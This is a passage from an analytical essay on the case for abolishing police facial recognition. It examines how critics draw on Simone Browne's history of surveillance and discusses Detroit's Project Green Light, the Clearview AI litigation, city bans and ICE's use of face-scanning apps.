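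Hassein proposes banning police from using facial recognition and suggests that programmers develop ways to fool it. He cites Fanon but doesn't cite Browne in the text or the notes. His essay shows that the case against inclusion could develop without visibly drawing on her work.

*Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way* (Samudzi, 2019) cites *Dark Matters*, misspelling Browne's name as "Brown." Zoé Samudzi uses the book for the racial history of the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether anyone is watching. Bentham imagined it while traveling on a ship that carried eighteen enslaved young women below deck. Samudzi also draws on Browne's discussion of the "banopticon," Didier Bigo's word for surveillance that sorts people by the risk they supposedly pose. Both ideas place facial recognition within a longer history, but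 her argument against improving the technology doesn't depend on them.

Samudzi addresses the claim that better software would prevent wrongful arrests. She concedes that the errors were serious. In trials by London's Metropolitan Police, 98.1 percent of identifications were false positives, presumably as a share of the system's alerts, not of all the faces it scanned. Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. She replies that American police regularly arrest Black people for "fitting the description," and that the prison system exists less to catch the right people than to maintain a pool of cheap labor. She offers little support for this last claim, but her argument doesn't need it, because a habit of arresting the wrong people is enough to show that better software wouldn't end wrongful arrests.

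Her title is harder to defend. Software that fails to detect Black faces may hide a Black demonstrator from a camera, but misidentification can bring the police to the wrong Black person's door. Keeping the software inaccurate is therefore unreliable protection while police still use it. Hassein's proposal to forbid its use would protect people from both correct and false matches.

By September 2019, researchers were discussing the drawbacks of inclusion in workshops as well as essays. That month, they held a workshop called *Please do not include us*.

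### Police searches and school lunches

The case against inclusion is strongest for police identification. A person the police are looking for usually gains nothing from being found, and may only have attended a protest. Better accuracy would still help people whom the software wrongly matches, but it would do so by making the whole system more effective.

When people need a scan to obtain something, the harm comes from not being recognized. Benjamin's own chapter gives the example of Aadhaar, India's twelve-digit identity number, which is linked to biometric records and required for hundreds of welfare programs. She cites reports of children going without school lunches because the system could not authenticate them. The same reasoning applies to facial recognition at a benefits office or an exam. Samudzi also concedes that automation can be useful to disabled and elderly people, who would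 presumably need it to work on their faces too.

Benjamin objects to Aadhaar because a supposedly voluntary program leaves people with no practical way to refuse. If the scans were more accurate, some of the children who now go without food would get it, but people would still have no practical way to refuse. An alternative form of identification would help both the people the scanner rejects and those who don't want to use it. It would also fit Browne's demand, which Benjamin quoted in 2016, that people have a right to their own body data.

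Officially, travelers can decline the face scan at security checkpoints in American airports, but Buolamwini told PRINT that most don't know this, and that many of those her group surveyed had never noticed the signs.

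## Arguments for abolishing police facial recognition

Critics want police to stop using facial recognition for different reasons. Some object that the software misidentifies people, especially Black people, and they would have little left to object to if errors became rare and affected everyone equally. Others object to what police use the software for. They think a system that never made a mistake would be worse, because it would find everyone the police were looking for. This second group argues for abolition, which means ending a police technology instead of improving or regulating it.

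Campaigners often make both objections at once. MediaJustice's *Defund Facial Recognition* summarizes an essay for The Atlantic in which the activist Malkia Devich-Cyril argued that demands to defund the police must include a ban on facial recognition and other technology that police use against Black people.

### The historical argument

Abolitionists who draw on Browne seldom set out their argument in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

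1. American policing has long forced Black people to be visible and identifiable.
2. Police facial recognition serves the same function.
3. More accurate software would serve that function better.
4. Technical improvement therefore can't remove the harm, and police should stop using the technology.

Browne supplies the first premise with her history of lantern laws, branding and runaway notices. She also supplies much of the second, although her detailed modern cases come from borders and airports, not police searches. The third is implicit in her history, and Hassein and Benjamin stated it outright. The call for abolition comes from the critics, as Browne's "critical biometric consciousness" did not require anyone to stop using biometrics.

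The argument has a gap just before its conclusion. If the first three premises are true, better software won't help, but a legislature could still restrict whom police may search for, in which cases and with whose permission. To rule this out, an abolitionist has to show that police would ignore such limits or that the harm would remain even if police followed them.

### Three writers who use Browne

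Chris Gilliard, who writes about privacy and digital discrimination, begins *Friction-Free Racism*, published in Real Life, by describing the eight years he taught in a summer program at a university in Detroit. Every year, someone from the engineering faculty reprimanded him for using the photocopier, and some refused to believe that he taught there. Gilliard asks whether it would be better if such people could silently identify him with a device. He thinks they would only become "more comfortable and protected in their racism." He would also lose the confrontations, from which he could at least learn how people in the building saw him and how safe he was.

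Gilliard credits Browne for the history of anthropometry, the system of body measurements that Alphonse Bertillon introduced in 1883 to identify criminals. He also credits her for the concept of digital epidermalization, which he extends to software said to read a person's race, emotions or propensity for violence. He adds a point of his own, that companies and governments have invested so heavily in these tools that critics often end up asking for fairer or better regulated versions "rather than their abolishment."

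His argument applies only partly to police searches. He holds that no measurement can determine who someone is apart from the social history behind their identity, which is a good objection to software that infers character from a face. Police usually ask a narrower question, such as whether the man in a video is the man on a driver's license, and software can answer it correctly without assigning him to any category. The point about silence applies better, because a person whose face police run through a database may never find out, and so can't object the way Gilliard could at the copier.

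In *Fitting the description*, Damien Williams (2020) argues that some technologies are "unjust at their core" and that nobody can innovate on them responsibly. He begins with slave patrols, which hunted people whom the law treated as both the stolen property and the thieves. He then discusses the measurement of Black bodies through phrenology and lung capacity tests, and COINTELPRO, the FBI program that monitored and undermined Black political movements. He concludes that police would use facial recognition software for the same purposes even if more Black faces were added to its training data.

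This is nearly the whole historical argument, but Browne contributes little to it. Damien Williams cites her once in his article, alongside Benjamin, for the view that we should ask whether to use these systems at all. He relies on other writers for the history of slave patrols.

Two of his claims are also too broad. Slave patrols explain the origins of policing better in the South than in northern cities, where police forces grew largely out of night watches. He also says that most facial recognition systems are trained on mugshots, in which Black people are overrepresented, but we might expect software trained that way to do well on Black faces. Police do search mugshot collections, but this affects who is exposed to a false match, not how the software was trained.

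Damien Williams is more convincing when he says people should keep asking technology companies what they count as policing. Within one week in June 2020, IBM said it would leave the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police. Days later, the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Microsoft had recently tried to sell it to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration.

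Browne matters most to the third text, Inquest's *From the Branding Iron to Digital Faceprints*. Its writer takes from her the history of branding and the concepts of digital epidermalization and critical biometric consciousness, then proposes that abolitionists build on that history of branding. The main example is a video from Aurora, Illinois, in which masked Border Patrol agents stop a sixteen-year-old boy on a bicycle. The boy tells them he is a US citizen but has only a school ID. One agent asks another, "Can you do facial?", and an agent photographs the boy's face, which takes about ten seconds.

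The scene closely matches what Browne described at the border, where officials trust a machine's output about a person over the person's own account. But the recording stops before anyone learns the result, so it doesn't show whether the result matched what the boy had said.

The essay's main legal example is awkward for its argument. Maryland police arrested Alonzo King for assault in 2009, swabbed his cheek for DNA and matched him to an unsolved 2003 rape, of which he was convicted. The Supreme Court upheld the swab in 2013 by five votes to four. The Inquest writer reasons that if judges consider a swab a minor intrusion, they are unlikely to object to a scan that involves no touching. That is a fair worry about the law, but a defender of biometrics would also cite King's case, because a correct match solved a serious crime. The writer never weighs that benefit against the intrusion.

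### Renderos v. Clearview AI

The same writer says that the plaintiffs in *Renderos v. Clearview AI* challenged the racial logic of surveillance instead of asking for better tools. Their legal claims are narrower. Clearview copies photographs from social media, turns the faces into templates and sells police the means to search them. Four activists and two groups, Mijente and NorCal Resist, sued the company in California in 2021. *Renderos et al v Clearview et al (Facial Recognition Surveillance)*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Just Futures Law, says the suit also named four law enforcement agencies as defendants. The plaintiffs want the court to stop Clearview from collecting biometric data in California and make it delete the data it holds on Californians, according to KQED's *California Activists Sue Facial Recognition Firm for Illegal Data Collection*.

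The plaintiffs' account of the harm does involve race. Government Technology reported their argument that Clearview endangers activists from communities that police have historically targeted. But Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re* (2022) lists their claims as invasion of privacy, violation of the right of publicity and unfair competition, none of which requires proof of discrimination. The judge let the case proceed. He saw nothing unlawful in copying photographs from the internet or selling products to police, and thought the dispute concerned the steps in between, when Clearview analyzes the faces and keeps the results.

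An appeals court also allowed the case to continue in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, 2025). It has not yet gone to trial. According to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*, a jury trial was set for March 1, 2027, which would be the first in any case against Clearview.

To win their privacy claim, the plaintiffs must show a recognized privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion of privacy. SCOCAblog's *Using Proposition 11 to revive California’s privacy right* notes that courts rejected 80 percent of claims under California's constitutional privacy right between 2009 and 2021. Clearview will probably answer that it helps police reduce crime, but the appeals court has already observed that Clearview's government customers do that work, not Clearview.

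A victory would take Californians out of one company's database, but police could still search mugshots and license photographs. A settlement might achieve even less. In a separate national case, Clearview agreed to give the people in its database a 23 percent stake in the company. Attorneys general from 24 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the deal didn't require the company to change its conduct. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeals court has since thrown out the settlement.

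### Detroit and Project Green Light

In Detroit, a majority-Black city, campaigners opposed a system that the police were already building. *A Critical Summary of Detroit's Project Green Light and its Greater Context* (Urban, Yesh-Brochstein et al., 2019) describes how businesses paid to install cameras that sent live video to police headquarters. Eight gas stations joined on January 1, 2016, and by June 2019 the program had more than 550 locations, including churches and reproductive health centers. *Speculative Criminality at Home* (Baker, 2025) examines the program in rental housing and argues that it bypasses tenants' rights.

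In 2017 Detroit signed a three-year contract for facial recognition, worth just over $1 million. It had asked for software that could handle at least 100 live video feeds at once. The database held 8 million criminal photographs and 32 million from licenses and state IDs, so it covered almost everyone in Michigan, Black or white. Any racial inequality in the system's use would therefore depend heavily on where the cameras stood and whose faces police chose to search.

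Tawana Petty, an organizer who helped research that report, called for a ban during the protests of 2020. Her *Why Detroit Must Ban Facial Recognition* starts with the software's errors. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and children and held him for more than 30 hours because software wrongly matched his photograph to surveillance footage. Petty also cites the police chief's admission that the software was wrong up to 96 percent of the time. The chief was estimating the error rate if officers relied on the software alone, not reporting the results of an audit of the algorithm.

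Petty then calls surveillance "the foundation of modern policing" and traces it back to the branding of enslaved people and the lantern laws. She pairs two of Browne's main examples without naming her, and indirect influence seems likely. But when Wildgen asked in *Racial Disparities in Facial Recognition Technology Use in Policing* how she came to the issue, Petty mentioned the history of COINTELPRO, her own research with Detroit residents, the campaign group Fight for the Future and Georgetown's privacy center. Petty also recommends more lighting in public places as a cheap way to improve safety without racial bias, which fits awkwardly with the many examples in Browne's history of light serving the people watching.

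Other opponents in Detroit relied on similar sources. Urban and colleagues don't mention Browne in their text. Riverwise's *Detroiters want to be seen, not heard* (2019) cited two Georgetown reports and "Gender Shades," which it misdated to 2015. The petition *End Facial Recognition* compared the city's policing to COINTELPRO and cited the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Michael Oliver, both Black men. In Community Resource Hub's *Detroit's Project Green Light and the "New Jim Code"*, activists borrowed the term "New Jim Code" from Benjamin rather than Browne.

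The campaign won limits on the technology but not its abolition. Petty had urged the city council not to renew the facial recognition contract. Eric Williams's *Project Green Light* (2024), a presentation to Detroit's police oversight board, lists a $220,000 renewal in 2020. Robert Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000. It agreed to audit earlier cases and to bar police from arresting anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because a witness picked that person from a lineup based only on such a result.

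Petty told Wildgen that Detroit is far more surveilled now than when she began. She still wants a ban, but would accept a moratorium until racial disparities are gone. That moratorium could last indefinitely, because she thinks a fair system would require removing discrimination from every stage of research, design and use.

### Objections and replies

Lantern laws and facial recognition both make people identifiable, but that resemblance doesn't show that they have the same effects. Passports, fingerprints and license plates also make people identifiable, so if the resemblance were enough, the historical argument would apply to them as well. Some abolitionists might oppose many of these, but anyone else will want to know what police do with facial recognition.

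The evidence is patchy. Petty says Detroit accounts for nearly half of the known American cases in which police misidentified someone using facial recognition. Cases become known only if somebody discovers that police used the software, so Detroit's share may partly reflect closer scrutiny. The Georgetown report that Buolamwini and Gebru cited didn't count police searches by race. It argued that searches would fall disproportionately on African Americans, because police arrest them at higher rates and mugshot databases reflect those arrests.

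Accurate matches have caused harm too. Arnett recounts in *Black Lives Monitored* how New York police used facial recognition on video of a protest to trace Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, through his Instagram profile. According to Urban and colleagues, the Baltimore police searches that Hassein cited picked out protesters with outstanding warrants. These cases support the second premise as it applies to protest, but they can't show how often police use the software this way rather than to search for robbers or missing children. We would learn much more from counts of searches by race, offense and outcome.

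Defenders also point to falling crime. Detroit officials reported that violent crime had fallen by 48 percent since 2015 at the first eight Green Light sites, and by 23 percent across all sites. Urban and colleagues replied that nobody had compared these places with similar ones outside the program, and that crime in the city had been falling for years. Researchers later made that comparison, and Eric Williams quotes the National Institute of Justice's conclusion that there was no statistically significant difference in violent crime reports between participating businesses and matched businesses outside the program.

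That result weakens the case for the cameras, but it doesn't isolate the effect of facial recognition. Closer monitoring might also lead people to report more crimes, which would hide a real decline. The software could still have helped solve particular cases, which an average wouldn't show. Abolitionists reply that cities would prevent more crime by spending the money on housing, food and jobs. They may well be right, though Urban and colleagues' evidence that crime rises when public assistance falls short doesn't show how much safer Detroit could have become with the million dollars it spent on software.

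The most important objection to abolition is that the law can restrict facial recognition without banning it. Hu (2025) studies the investigation into the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York and looks to European regulation as a model for comparison. The European Union's AI Act bars companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, and allows police to identify people in live video only for certain purposes. Detroit's settlement is a more modest example of restriction without a ban.

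Abolitionists answer that police don't follow the rules. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation which found that officers routinely arrested the top match without investigating first, even though they were supposed to treat a match as a lead. The rules can also be weak from the start. Detroit's 2019 draft policy let police use facial recognition at protests if their superiors approved, and put the head of the program in sole charge of complaints about its bias.

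This reply fills much of the gap in the historical argument with recent evidence about police conduct. It also raises a problem for abolitionists, since police could break a ban too. A ban would probably be harder to evade, though, because officers without the software would have to get someone else to run the search.

### New Orleans, Minnesota and the bans

A ban on police facial recognition software alone would not shut down a private camera network in New Orleans. The city council banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then allowed it again in 2022 for investigating violent crime. That same year, Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, added facial recognition to its own cameras. Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* cites an estimate of more than 5,000 cameras by 2025. The system can raise an alarm when a "blacklisted"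 person approaches, but the nonprofit doesn't explain how it compiles its blacklists. In The Fulcrum's *On Live Facial Recognition in the City*, a resident opposing a proposed ordinance on live facial recognition describes a camera that follows their bicycle down the block every day.

A city also can't forbid federal agents to use facial recognition. During an immigration operation in Minnesota in 2026, agents used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a stranger's face and searches several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, object to the software's errors and to the greater exposure of Black migrants to surveillance. As evidence of the errors, they link to "Gender Shades," which tested gender classification, not facial recognition. Their point about exposure doesn't depend on error rates. Agents in the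 street don't know a person's immigration status before the scan, so they also scan citizens, and the government can keep the data and share it between agencies.

In July 2026, Cushing and Masnick's site Techdirt reported on a leaked document showing that agents throughout Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had access to facial recognition apps. Inquest reports a recent $9.2 million agreement between ICE and Clearview.

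City bans have a mixed record. Allied Media Projects' *News and updates from Detroit Community Technology Project* listed San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, among the early adopters, and Boston followed. Petty has reluctantly concluded that most predominantly Black cities are unlikely to join them, especially where crime is a serious problem. She cites the reversal in New Orleans, but says a ban in Jackson, Mississippi, appears to have survived. She describes Jackson as about half Black, but the 2020 census put the figure near 80 percent, which makes the city a clearer exception than she suggests.

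### The same conclusion without Browne

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants a ban on police use whether or not the software is accurate. Guariglia, who writes for the group, argues mainly from the technology's danger and police misconduct. Browne's ideas may still have influenced EFF, because its case against facial recognition also cites the lantern laws and, like Greene, overstates whom they covered. The laws are public records, so this doesn't prove that the group took the example from her.

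For private companies, EFF prefers strict consent rules to a ban, and wants people to be able to sue companies that break the rules. Its model is an Illinois law. The proposal resembles Browne's demand for rights over one's own body data, but Illinois passed the law in 2008, two years before her article appeared.

Selinger and Hartzog (2020) offer a clearer contrast in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement From Using Facial Recognition Technology*. They saw the Black Lives Matter protests as a turning point for action, but they base their case on threats to privacy, free expression and democratic accountability, which would justify a ban even in a country with no history of slavery.
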